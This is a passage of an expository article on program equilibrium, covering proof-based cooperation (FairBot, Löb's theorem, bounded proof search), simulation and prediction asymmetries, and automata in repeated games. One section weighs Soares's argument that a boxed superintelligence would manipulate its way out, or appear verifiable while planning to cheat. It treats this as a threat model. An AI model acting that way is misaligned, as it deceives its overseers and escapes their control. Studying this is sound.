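Suppose player 1 can run only one simulation, and it sees player 3 defect. Player 3 may be greedy, or it may be punishing player 2 for defecting earlier. If player 1 fines player 3 in the second case, the money goes to player 2, who defected first. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, loses 3 through player 3's retaliation and receives 3 from the fine, so it ends up 5 ahead. Cooper and colleagues show that player 1 can't solve this by choosing at random which player to simulate.

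A program that sees the whole simulated history can punish whoever defected first. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, its expected gain is 5*q*. Each of the others detects the defection with probability at least (1 − ε)*q*, so player 2's expected loss is at least 6(1 − ε)*q*. This loss exceeds the gain if ε is below one sixth, so the punishment works even without shared randomness.

In some three-player games, the order of defections doesn't matter. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, for example, a defection harms both other players equally, so it works as a punishment no matter who defected first. Each program in this game can simulate one of the other players at random and copy that player's action, as long as ε is at most one third.

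### Without shared randomness

If the players share no list of random numbers, each program draws its own and passes them to the copies it runs, so each simulates a different history. As Oesterheld explained to Filan, one player may see a third player defect and punish it, while the other sees everyone cooperating and carries on as normal. The programs still halt, but their punishments may not coincide with the offence or with each other.

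Cooper and colleagues work out which payoffs these programs can still reach. Roughly, a player that deviates with probability *q* must expect each of the others to notice with probability at most *q*, independently of what it actually does and of whether anyone else notices. The payoffs are stable only if no player can gain from a deviation under these conditions. The game between Strong and Weak is a borderline case. If Weak noticed with probability exactly *q*, Strong would lose a little by occasionally taking. The actual probability is slightly lower, so Strong can make the tiny profit calculated earlier.

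Lack of coordination does no harm when every player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, as in the game with the enforcer, because it then doesn't matter whether the punishments coincide. Cooper and colleagues prove that a folk theorem holds in such games even without shared randomness, for all feasible payoffs strictly above the minimax values.

Looking back over several rounds also helps when an agreement calls for random actions. In the example game with a harm of 2, the best agreement for Weak has Strong share two thirds of the time. A device that observes only one action can't distinguish those odds from one half. The newer programs can replace the odds with a fixed sequence of actions over the simulated rounds, such as two Shares followed by a Take. The real round is chosen at random, so the overall odds are still approximately right, and the other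 player can check each simulated action against the sequence. Cooper and colleagues give a trust game in which this method supports an equilibrium that Oesterheld's original program can't.

Other punishments work only if two parties carry them out together. In another of their examples, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, the lawyer enforces an equal split and everyone gets 9 after costs. A pirate who hires a lawyer alone can't stop a defector.

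Each pirate's minimax value is at most 9, so Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which all three get 10. But if they use the programs described above without shared randomness, and pirate 1 defects with probability three quarters, the other two notice independently and often fail to hire a lawyer at the same time. Pirate 1 then averages more than 10, getting at least 10.75 if they respond with lawyers and about 10.66 or more if they respond by defecting.

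Cleverer simulation doesn't solve this. Cooper and colleagues consider all programs that learn about the others only by running them and that don't use failure to halt against the others. Each time such a program runs, it has a maximum simulation depth that depends on its random numbers. A player can deviate only when its own depth is large, and the others can detect this only by simulating one level deeper.

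Pirate 1 reaches depth *t* or more at least three quarters of the time. To deter it from defecting at those depths, pirate 2 must reach depth *t* + 1 at least three quarters of the time. But pirate 2 could also defect at those depths, so pirate 1 must reach depth *t* + 2 at least three quarters of the time to deter it. By the same argument, the pirates must reach every greater depth at least three quarters of the time, which a program that halts can't do. So simulation without shared randomness can't give the pirates 10 each, and it falls short of Tennenholtz's theorem.

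The proof uses three players because the punishment requires two of them. For two players, Cooper and colleagues show that their impossibility result does not rule out a large class of efficient outcomes, but they don't know whether simulation can always reach those outcomes.

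## Commitments that check the other side by proof or partial information

Weak's device can also work out what Strong's program will do without running it, by searching for a mathematical proof. For example, it can prove from the text of the one-word program "share" that the program will share.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyse a program called FairBot that works this way. It cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs start from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms also allow proofs about programs, because a number can encode a program's text. A version for Weak is:

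```
IF there is a proof that Strong's program shares with this program
    THEN  comply
    ELSE  resist
```

Strong can't trick this device as long as the axioms prove only true statements. The device complies only if there is a proof that Strong shares, so whenever it complies, Strong does share. A Strong that takes therefore gets exactly 3, whereas it would get 3 + 6ε against a device that complies with probability ε without checking. Taking only occasionally doesn't help Strong either, because there is no proof that such a program shares, so Weak resists every time.

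### Why two cautious programs cooperate

Strong could simply submit "share". But suppose it submits a program as cautious as Weak's, which shares if there is a proof that Weak complies and otherwise takes. Each program's action now depends on a proof about the other's, and two outcomes seem equally consistent. If both proofs exist, Strong shares and Weak complies. If neither exists, Strong takes and Weak resists.

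In fact, they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this for two FairBots in an unpublished draft, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □A for "there is a proof of A" and ⊢ A for "the axioms prove A". Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ □A → A, then ⊢ A.

In words, if the axioms prove "if A has a proof, then A is true", then they prove A itself. So the axioms can prove that conditional only for statements they can prove anyway, which is surprising because it seems safe to assert about any statement.

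The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L has a proof, then A."

1. Suppose L has a proof. Then there is also a proof that L has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that arithmetic can reproduce.
2. Combining L with the fact that L has a proof yields A. So A has a proof.
3. By assumption, if A has a proof, then A is true. So A is true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if L has a proof, then A. But that is L itself, so L now has a proof.
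5. Since L has a proof, A follows from step 4.

Now let S stand for "Strong shares" and W for "Weak complies". By the way the two programs work, □W → S and □S → W. A proof of "S and W" would contain a proof of each, so:

□(S and W) → (S and W)

Löb's theorem then gives a proof of "S and W". Both programs find the proofs they search for, and the payoffs are 6 and 4. They cooperate because each program cooperates if it finds a proof and refuses only if it finds none. As Barasz and colleagues point out, the argument doesn't depend on how the programs are written, so two FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate.

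FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues see this as a flaw, and their PrudentBot corrects it by also requiring a proof that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. Strong has good reason to want a similar program, which would share only if it could prove both that Weak complies with it and that Weak resists a program that always takes. If Weak always complied, Strong's program would take and get 9. Weak therefore has to make both its compliance and its resistance provable.

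Weak resists a taker because there is no proof that the taker shares, but Peano arithmetic can't establish that no such proof exists. Contradictory axioms would prove every statement, including that the taker shares, and Peano arithmetic can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. PrudentBot avoids this problem by adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

### Searching with a limited budget

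Oesterheld notes that FairBot is not a program in the usual sense, because no procedure can determine in every case whether a statement has a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", which considers only proofs of at most *k* characters. It tries every string up to that length in alphabetical order. This would be too slow to use in practice, but the authors expect their results to hold for verifiers that search more cleverly.

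Two copies of DUPOC still cooperate if their limit *k* is large enough, as Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Neither has to prove that the other proves that the first proves something, and so on, which no proof of *k* characters could contain. Their cooperation follows from the paper's bounded version of Löb's theorem. Suppose the axioms prove, for every large *k*, that a certain statement about *k* is true if it has a proof of at most *k* characters. Then for every sufficiently large *k*, the statement does have such a proof.

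The limit also matters when Strong has far more computing power. Critch and colleagues prove that no opponent can exploit DUPOC, whatever its limit. A Weak that can search only proofs of up to ten characters is as safe from deception as one that can search proofs of up to a trillion. But it can't recognise cooperation, because even the proof that "share" shares is longer than ten characters, so it would resist everyone and always end up with nothing.

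The opposite default is much riskier for Weak. With proofs limited to ten characters, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") cooperates with a program that always defects, because the proof that the program defects is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, which Critch and colleagues put at around 200,000 pages, it finds the proof and defects.

Weak should use DUPOC's default for the same reason that a device running Strong's program should resist when time runs out.

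### When Strong gives in and Weak can't tell

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong by hand, so Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, wrote theirs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their framework, about 159,000 lines long, shows, for example, that a program Critch and colleagues had expected to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator defects against everyone.

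Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux and colleagues, who call the programs DupocBot and CupodBot, also show that in their proof system DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for every *k*.

The argument uses the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot produces CupodBot. The axioms are chosen to treat the two actions symmetrically, so the same swap turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. When a program meets its swapped version, the two must therefore take opposite actions. DupocBot can't be exploited, so it can't cooperate while CupodBot defects. DupocBot must therefore defect while CupodBot cooperates.

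The programs don't refer to payoffs, so the result carries over to the example game. If Strong submits DupocBot and Weak submits CupodBot, Strong takes, Weak complies, and the payoffs are 9 and 1. If they swap programs, Strong shares, but Weak fails to recognise this and resists, so the payoffs are 3 and 0.

Strong shares here only because its search for a proof that Weak resists found nothing. To prove that Strong shares, Weak would have to prove that this search fails, which may take more than *k* characters even though the search covers only proofs of up to *k*. How much longer the proof must be is related to an open problem in logic. Duclaux and colleagues consider 78 pairings among twelve programs, and nine of the outcomes depend on this problem. The outcome between DupocBot and a PrudentBot with the same limit also depends on it: they cooperate if the necessary proofs are short enough,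 and otherwise both defect. If Strong wants Weak to trust it, it should therefore share unconditionally, or because a search succeeded, rather than because one failed.

### Seeing only part of the program

So far, Weak has been able to read Strong's whole program. Duclaux and colleagues also model partial transparency, in which a program receives only a belief about its opponent. This belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted, and it depends on which one the opponent did submit.

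A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always change what its program does without changing what the other side observes. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have them, and neither randomises between programs, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as those of the original game without programs. In the example game, Weak has no leverage even if only Strong has undetectable deviations. Strong would switch to taking whenever Weak complied, and Weak would still comply, because complying gets it at least 1 and resisting gets it 0. The only equilibrium outcome is therefore (9, 1).

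This can happen even if Weak tests Strong's program extensively, as long as the program can distinguish the tests from the real game.

Duclaux and colleagues studied the cases in between with computer experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. They used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot, an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. Each program cooperates only if it assigns a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with, so a higher α makes a program more cautious.

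They measure transparency as the fraction of a player's uncertainty about the opponent's identity that its information removes. A transparency of 0 means the information reveals nothing, and 1 means it identifies the opponent. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice between three equally likely programs. In one set of experiments, players were more likely to confuse programs that behave similarly, and in the other, programs with similar code.

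The researchers calculated all the equilibria for each combination of transparency and caution. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution α | Confusing similar behaviour | Confusing similar code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
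| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Below them, the populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

These results suggest that conditional cooperation can survive a good deal of uncertainty, but the exact thresholds deserve less weight because they depend on the assumption that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. The two players are also equally transparent and have the same payoffs, so the experiments don't cover a Strong that can read Weak better than Weak can read it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. The simulations show which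 equilibrium a large population drifts towards, but two parties in a single encounter may reach a different one.

### How much misreading the threat can survive

Suppose Weak's device in the example game mistakes a Share for a Take, or a Take for a Share, with probability *e*. If Strong shares, it gets 6 when the device is right and 3 when the device is wrong, or 6 − 3*e* on average. If Strong takes, it gets 3 when the device is right and 9 when the device is wrong, or 3 + 6*e* on average. Sharing is at least as good for Strong as taking if 6 − 3*e* ≥ 3 + 6*e*, or *e* ≤ 1/3, so the device has to be right at least two thirds of the time.

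| Misreading *e* | Strong's payoff from sharing | Strong's payoff from taking | Weak's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1/3 | 5 | 5 | 2.67 if Strong shares |
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

Weak's payoff falls gradually up to the threshold and then drops sharply. Just past the threshold, Strong takes, and Weak resists about two thirds of the time. Weak's payoff there is about a third of a unit, less than the 1 it would get with no device.

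The two kinds of error don't have to be equally common. Let *p* be the probability that Weak complies when Strong shares, and *r* the probability that it complies when Strong takes. Strong prefers to share if and only if *p* is more than twice *r*.

Too much caution can therefore leave Weak worse off. A device that always complies with a sharer and complies with a taker 40% of the time deters Strong and gives Weak its full 4. A device that never complies with a taker but fails to recognise a sharer 30% of the time also deters Strong, but gives Weak only 2.8.

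A more harmful threat can make up for some misreading. If resistance harmed Strong by 9 units instead of 6, the threat would hold until *e* reached 0.4. But no amount of harm is enough once *e* reaches one half, because the device is then no more accurate than a coin toss.

If Strong can choose how to write its program, the *r* that matters is the one for the most deceptive program it can find. Even if a device correctly identifies 99% of programs that take, Strong will look for one of the remaining 1%, so high average accuracy isn't enough.

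### Could humans check a superintelligence?

Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, argues that humans couldn't use this kind of bargain with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He imagines people who have locked one in a computer. It wants only to make paperclips, and they offer to release it in exchange for half of the universe later. He expects such an AI to hack or manipulate its way out, but sets that aside.

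Here, the humans are Weak and the AI is Strong. Releasing the AI counts as complying, and keeping it locked up counts as resisting. The AI would lose half as much by keeping its promise as by staying locked up, the same ratio as in the example game. So the humans would have to be at least twice as likely to release an AI that will keep its promise as one that won't.

Soares thinks people would release an AI that plans to cheat as often as one that plans to keep its deal with them, because they can't tell the two apart. They might look at either AI's code, guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep the deal, and release it because they expect worse odds from the next AI. The AI gets out either way and makes twice as many paperclips by cheating.

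For a bargain to work, Soares argues, people's decision about this particular AI must depend on whether it would keep its side. It doesn't help if they can usually tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones.

Soares agrees that the AI would have an incentive to make itself easy to check if that were the only way to get out, but says it would have an even stronger incentive to merely appear easy to check. The payoffs in the example game support his claim. Compared with meeting resistance, Strong gains 3 by really sharing and 6 by taking while appearing to share.

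The stronger incentive matters only if Strong can find a deception that works. However intelligent Strong is, it can't deceive a sound proof checker, and its best option is to submit a program that provably shares. So the reply succeeds in program games. It would apply to humans and a superintelligence only if the humans had a comparably reliable test.

Such a test would have to cover far more than one short program. The AI would act on its promise long after its release, perhaps after redesigning itself, and a hidden part of its mind might override the commitment. Soares argues that if the humans see only a mass of numbers they don't understand, an honest AI can't offer any argument that a dishonest one couldn't copy. The humans would also need to check that the AI had promised what they wanted.

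Soares adds that anyone who could check all this could probably build an AI that wanted to help them, and wouldn't need to bargain. That is less convincing as a general rule, because checking something is often easier than creating it. For example, Weak can verify a short proof that took Strong a year to find. Soares also describes a scheme in which people keep the AI locked up unless it gives them the code of a second AI and they can verify that this second AI would serve them. He presents this as a simpler alternative to bargaining, but it is still a conditional commitment that relies on people being able to check the code.

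One commenter on Soares's post sees no obstacle to humans winning small concessions from an AI if they are impossible to manipulate and can fully understand an AI that tries to be clear, but accepts that these assumptions are enormous. The commenter adds that competition could weaken the humans' position. If a rival laboratory is about to release another AI, the first AI might do better by refusing the humans and making a deal with the new one. Staying locked up would then be less bad for it, so the humans could threaten it with less harm.

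### Asking for less

Another commenter agrees with Soares about large shares of the universe, but says he hasn't ruled out that an AI would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what humans want. Small requests do need much less reliable checking. If the concession costs Strong *c* and resistance costs it *h*, Strong prefers to share when:

*r*/*p* < 1 − *c*/*h*

In the example game, *c*/*h* is one half. If *c* is a millionth of *h*, Weak needs to be just over a millionth less likely to comply with a taker than with a sharer, and even very poor checking might achieve that.

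Soares considers this possibility for a single star system, a minute fraction of the reachable universe. He thinks a superintelligence could become confident enough to refuse the humans even this, by gathering evidence that their decision didn't depend on its own. It would need about 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence, which it could get by scanning brains or by observing that its keepers had looked in the wrong part of its code. By the same measure, refusing a millionth of the reachable universe would take about 20 coin tosses' worth, and a trillionth about 40.

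If Soares is right about the star system, poor checking won't get humans the larger shares the commenter has in mind either. The AI would need some other reason to give humans those shares, such as a slight concern for their preferences or a goal for which the last few resources are almost worthless. Soares grants that an asteroid is easier to get than a star, but he still expects humans to get nothing.

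His estimate of how certain the AI could become is, as he says, a guess, and the case for small concessions depends heavily on it. Weak also gains leverage only if sharing makes it *more* likely to comply, so a slight correlation between the two decisions isn't enough if it might be negative. A third commenter suggests that an AI may see some correlation between its own choice and the humans', but compares its effect to shuffling a deck that is already in random order.

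## When only the stronger party can predict the other

The humans in Soares's story fail because they can't read the AI. But Weak doesn't always need to read Strong's program. In the example game, it only has to see whether Strong shares or takes. Suppose Weak has no insight into Strong's program, while Strong can predict everything Weak will do. In some games, this imbalance works in Weak's favour.

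Vladimir Slepnev described a game in 2011 in which only the stronger player can predict the other, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) retells it. A human and an artificial agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. The agent can simulate the human completely, and the human has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that if he writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, because a dollar is better than nothing. This is what happens, so the agent gets the smaller share even though it is the better predictor.

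Soares and Fallenstein find this uncomfortable, because it seems wrong that predicting better should make an agent worse off. The human can work out the agent's answer even though he can't simulate it, because he knows that it foresees his number and will choose the best response to whatever he writes.

Readers of *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post about the game, offered several explanations. One says the result would be the same if the human showed his number and left the room. Because the other player can predict him, he in effect chooses first, even though both write at the same time. Others compare the game to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One of them notes that a rock resting on the accelerator beats any intelligent driver, but that making oneself stupid to gain this advantage is as hard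 as any other way of committing.

The agent doesn't have to predict perfectly either. Suppose it recognises the human's number with probability *p*, and otherwise mistakes 9 for 5 or 5 for 9. Writing 5 always earns the human $5, because the agent answers with 5 or 1. Writing 9 earns him $9 if the agent recognises it and nothing if it doesn't, or $9*p* on average. Writing 9 therefore earns him more on average if *p* is above five ninths.

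The human's plan depends on the agent treating his number as fixed. If the agent always wrote 5 and the human knew this, he would write 5 too. But he chooses his number based on the agent's reputation, so an agent that wrote 5 this time would get nothing.

### Predicting whether Weak will switch the device on

In the number game, the human only has to write a number, but Weak's rule includes an action that Weak would rather not take when the time comes. If Strong predicts Weak perfectly, it will know whether Weak would take that action.

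Soares and Fallenstein examine this problem from the point of view of a threat's target. In their example, a researcher has a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy AI trading agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He has the agent's source code and can predict it perfectly, and he releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay.

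Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause. Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so an agent that follows this theory pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He would not release it if he foresaw that the agent would refuse. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent should choose a policy, which specifies an action for everything it might observe, instead of choosing the best action after each observation. Weak needs the same kind of policy, because resisting after a Take is worthwhile only as part of a plan that Strong foresees.

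An agent that chooses actions by their causal effects could still rewrite itself to refuse before the researcher obtained its code. If he already has a copy of the original code and bases his prediction on that, the agent can still rewrite itself before he decides, but doing so can't affect what the copy does. If the copy would refuse, the rewrite is unnecessary, and if the copy would pay, the rewrite makes the agent lose $150 million instead of $100 million. So the agent leaves itself unchanged, the researcher predicts this, and the blackmail goes ahead. An agent that was certain its copy would not make the change would pay $49 million to avoid making it.

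Weak faces the same problem if Strong relies on an old copy of Weak's program and doesn't inspect the device. If Strong has predicted that the device will be on, Strong shares, and Weak gets 4 whether or not the device is on. If Strong has predicted that it will be off, Strong takes, and having the device on lowers Weak's payoff by 1. If Weak reasons causally, it therefore leaves the device off. Strong predicts this and takes, so the payoffs are (9, 1).

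Suppose Weak instead recognises that it and the copy will reach the same decision. If both switch the device on, Strong shares and Weak gets 4. If neither does, Weak gets 1. So Weak switches the device on. Updateless decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein favour, is meant to capture this reasoning, though they acknowledge that nobody had yet formalised it in a fully satisfactory way. Weak can avoid the problem by letting Strong inspect the device, or by switching it on before Strong makes the copy.

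### Paying to look

In these examples, predicting the other player doesn't reduce the predictor's payoff. It does in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), which takes an ordinary two-player game and gives one player, the simulator, an extra action. The simulator can give up an amount *c* of its payoff to learn exactly what the other player will do, and it then plays its best response. The other player can't detect the simulation, or at least can't react to it.

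In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting a company called Bobble manage it with an AI. If Bobble cooperates, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it equally. If it defects, it takes all $150,000. Alice can also pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and find out which it will do. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
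|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without simulation, Bobble defects often enough in every equilibrium that Alice walks out, and both get nothing. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates with probability five sixths and otherwise trusts blindly. Simulating costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 if Bobble defects, so at a 7% defection rate she does equally well on average by simulating or trusting blindly. Bobble gets $25,000 from cooperating. Defecting gets it $150,000 one sixth of the time and nothing otherwise, which also averages $25,000. Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

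When simulation becomes cheaper, Bobble defects less often, with probability *c*/100, but Alice doesn't simulate more often. She simulates with probability five-sixths because that keeps Bobble indifferent, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on *c*. At a cost of $20,000, Alice's average gain falls to zero, and above that she has no reason to simulate.

Suppose someone subsidises Alice so that she makes a small profit each time she simulates Bobble. Simulating is then her best action whatever Bobble does, so she always does it. Bobble can rely on her to learn its choice and respond in her own best interest. In effect, Bobble moves first and Alice sees its move, which makes Bobble the Stackelberg leader. Bobble cooperates and gets a payoff of 25.

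Being the leader helped both players in that example, but it can also help the simulated player at the simulator's expense. In another game that Kovařík and colleagues study, the simulator chooses a row, the other player chooses a column, and the simulator's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the second player chooses Left because Left gives it a higher payoff in either row. The simulator therefore chooses Down and gets 2. With subsidised simulation, the second player knows that Left will lead to Down, which gives it 1, and that Right will lead to Up, which gives it 2. It chooses Right, and the simulator's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

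A Strong that reads Weak's plan in the example game is in the same position. If Strong always reads the plan and always best-responds, Weak can choose among four plans:

| Weak's plan | Strong's best response | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | Take | 9, 1 |
| Always resist | Either | 3, 0 |
| Comply only after a Share | Share | 6, 4 |
| Comply only after a Take | Take | 9, 1 |

Weak chooses the third plan and gets 4. Strong would do better if it couldn't read the plan and chose to take, and if Weak expected this and complied.

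Strong therefore has a reason not to look. Even if looking is free, (9, 1) remains an equilibrium as long as Strong can choose not to look. If looking reduces Strong's payoff by 0.6, there is also an equilibrium in which Strong looks a quarter of the time and otherwise takes without looking, while Weak adopts the third plan 20% of the time and otherwise always complies. Strong then averages 7.8 and Weak still averages 1, so Weak has no leverage. The third plan guarantees Weak its 4 only if Strong can't avoid seeing it or someone pays Strong to look.

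The other requirement is that Strong best-responds to what it sees. Kovařík and colleagues make this assumption to keep their first analysis simple, and note that it limits how widely their results apply. If the agent in the number game would answer 9 with 2, even though that would cost it a dollar, a human who knew this would have to ask for less. So the predicted party's advantage can disappear if the predictor binds itself not to give in.

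### Games in which predictability hurts

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation never helps the simulated player in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. In one of their examples, each player picks a whole number from 1 to *N*. The simulator wins 1 from the other player if the numbers match and loses 1 if they don't. With ten numbers and no simulation, the other player wins 0.8 on average by choosing at random. If simulating doesn't reduce the simulator's payoff, the other player loses 1 every time.

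Threats don't work in zero-sum games either, because no outcome is better for both players than the threatened one. Weak has leverage in the example game because both players prefer (6, 4) to (3, 0).

Simulation can also hurt both players if cooperation depends on a secret. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could start a successful business together and earn 100 each. One of them protects her profit with a four-letter password. The other could guess it, but there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means prison, so he doesn't try. If he could easily simulate her choice of password, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business. The same problem arises for Weak if its threat is safe only because Strong doesn't know where the device is.

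In the number-guessing and password examples, the simulator can foresee which number or password the other player will randomly pick, as well as the probability of each choice. Kovařík and colleagues point out that whether this is realistic depends on the setting. If the simulator can foresee only the probabilities, players who pick at random are as safe as they would be without simulation.

Weak also benefits if Strong can't foresee its random choices. Suppose Weak's device complies after a Share and resists a Take with a probability slightly above one half. If Strong knows only this probability, taking would give it slightly less than 6 on average, so it shares and Weak gets 4. If Strong can foresee each draw, it takes whenever the device will comply. Weak then averages only about 2.5, so it should make its threat certain against such an opponent.

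Unpredictability can also undo the cooperation between Alice and Bobble. If Alice can see how likely Bobble is to defect, but not whether it will, Bobble can defect just under 20% of the time. Alice still gains slightly on average by trusting it, but Bobble's average payoff rises from 25 to almost 50. Alice's gain is so small that she wouldn't pay even a modest fee to learn the probability.

### An unlimited player against a simple machine

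The weaker predictor can also gain an advantage when the players meet repeatedly. *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) matches a player with unlimited reasoning ability against one limited to strategies that a finite automaton can carry out.

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state determines its move, and the opponent's move then determines its next state. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. The weaker player could use this automaton, which starts in the first state:

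| State | Automaton's move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Defect | Reward | Demand |
| Reward | Cooperate | Demand | Punish |
| Punish | Defect | Demand | Punish |

An opponent that always cooperates gets 0 and 3 in turn, for an average of 1.5. An opponent that always defects gets 1. An opponent that defects only when the automaton is in the Reward state gets 0, then 4, then 0 again as it cooperates during the punishment, for an average of 1⅓. So the best response is to cooperate every time, although the automaton defects in every second round. The automaton then averages 3.5, more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation.

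Gilboa and Samet prove that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy against a large class of automata, meaning that it does at least as well as any other strategy against every automaton in the class. Roughly, the player experiments until it has learned how the automaton works, then plays the best response forever. The experiments don't lower the player's payoff, because only the average over an infinitely long game counts.

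In some games, the weaker player can exploit this to "blackmail" its opponent, as Gilboa and Samet put it. It can choose an automaton to which the opponent's best response is very generous, as in the table, and rely on the opponent to discover that response. The weaker player doesn't have to predict anything, because the opponent has no better choice than its dominant strategy.

The same approach works in a repeated version of the example game in which Strong and Weak move at the same time. One round of resistance after each Take is not quite enough, because Strong could take whenever Weak complies, alternate between payoffs of 9 and 3, and average 6, the same as it gets by always sharing. If Weak instead keeps resisting until Strong has shared twice in a row, that strategy gives Strong an average of only 5, so Strong does best by always sharing, and Weak gets 4 per round.

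### Why the automaton has to forgive

Gilboa and Samet's result requires the automaton to be connected, which means that the opponent's moves can bring it from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain that this excludes "vengeful" strategies, which may punish an early move forever.

Suppose one automaton defects forever if its opponent's first move is to defect, and another defects forever if that move is to cooperate. No first move is safe against both, so the unlimited player has no dominant strategy. Fortnow and Whang therefore allow a grace period, comparing a strategy only with others that make the same moves during some finite opening phase. They prove that there is a strategy that does at least as well as any of these against every finite automaton. This strategy first steers the automaton into a group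 of states that it can never leave and in which every state can be reached from every other. It then proceeds as in Gilboa and Samet's proof.

If Strong has to learn about the threat by testing it, Weak has a reason to avoid permanent punishment. Suppose Weak's device resists forever after the first Take. If Strong takes once as a test, it gets 3 in every later round and Weak gets nothing. If the device instead stops resisting after a few rounds, the same test hurts both players only for those rounds. Permanent punishment is less dangerous if Strong can read the device before moving.

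Learning by trial can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton that works like a combination lock. It defects until the opponent has made a particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. For any way of searching, an automaton with *n* states can have a sequence of *n* − 1 moves that the opponent won't have tried in the first 2^(*n*−1) rounds. With 41 states, that is more than a trillion rounds. Strong might never find the sequence by playing, even if it could quickly read it from the automaton's design.

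Even a complete description of the weaker party's strategy may not let the stronger party get the best possible payoff against it. Fortnow and Whang construct a fast strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that holds every opponent that is a computer program to an average payoff of at most 2.5, although an average of 4 is possible. The strategy goes through a list of all possible programs in phases, each twice as long as the one before. In each phase, it runs one program from the list for a set number of steps. If that program finishes in exactly that many steps and outputs the move the opponent made at a certain earlier point, the strategy defects for the whole phase.

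The opponent's own program is somewhere on the list, so the opponent faces such phases again and again. Each phase makes up about half of the game so far. The opponent gets at most 1 per round during the phase and at most 4 per round before it, which pulls its average down to 2.5. To get 4, an opponent would have to determine which programs on the list ever finish, and no computer can do this in general. So if Strong is a computer, however fast, it could predict each next move of this program and still be unable to compute a best response to it.

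### How much larger must the stronger machine be?

The automaton's advantage disappears in zero-sum games. Gilboa and Samet show that in these games the unlimited player can hold any finite automaton to its security level, the most it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. An automaton that can't randomize ends up losing almost every round, because its opponent eventually learns to predict it.

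Fortnow and Whang show that learning is also much faster in matching pennies than in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, a fast program can learn to beat any finite automaton in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the automaton's size. The automaton can't punish or reward its opponent, because the opponent can win 1 in every round whichever side of the coin the automaton shows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent can get at most 1 when the automaton defects and 4 when it cooperates. The automaton's control over the opponent's payoff makes both the combination lock and the blackmail possible.

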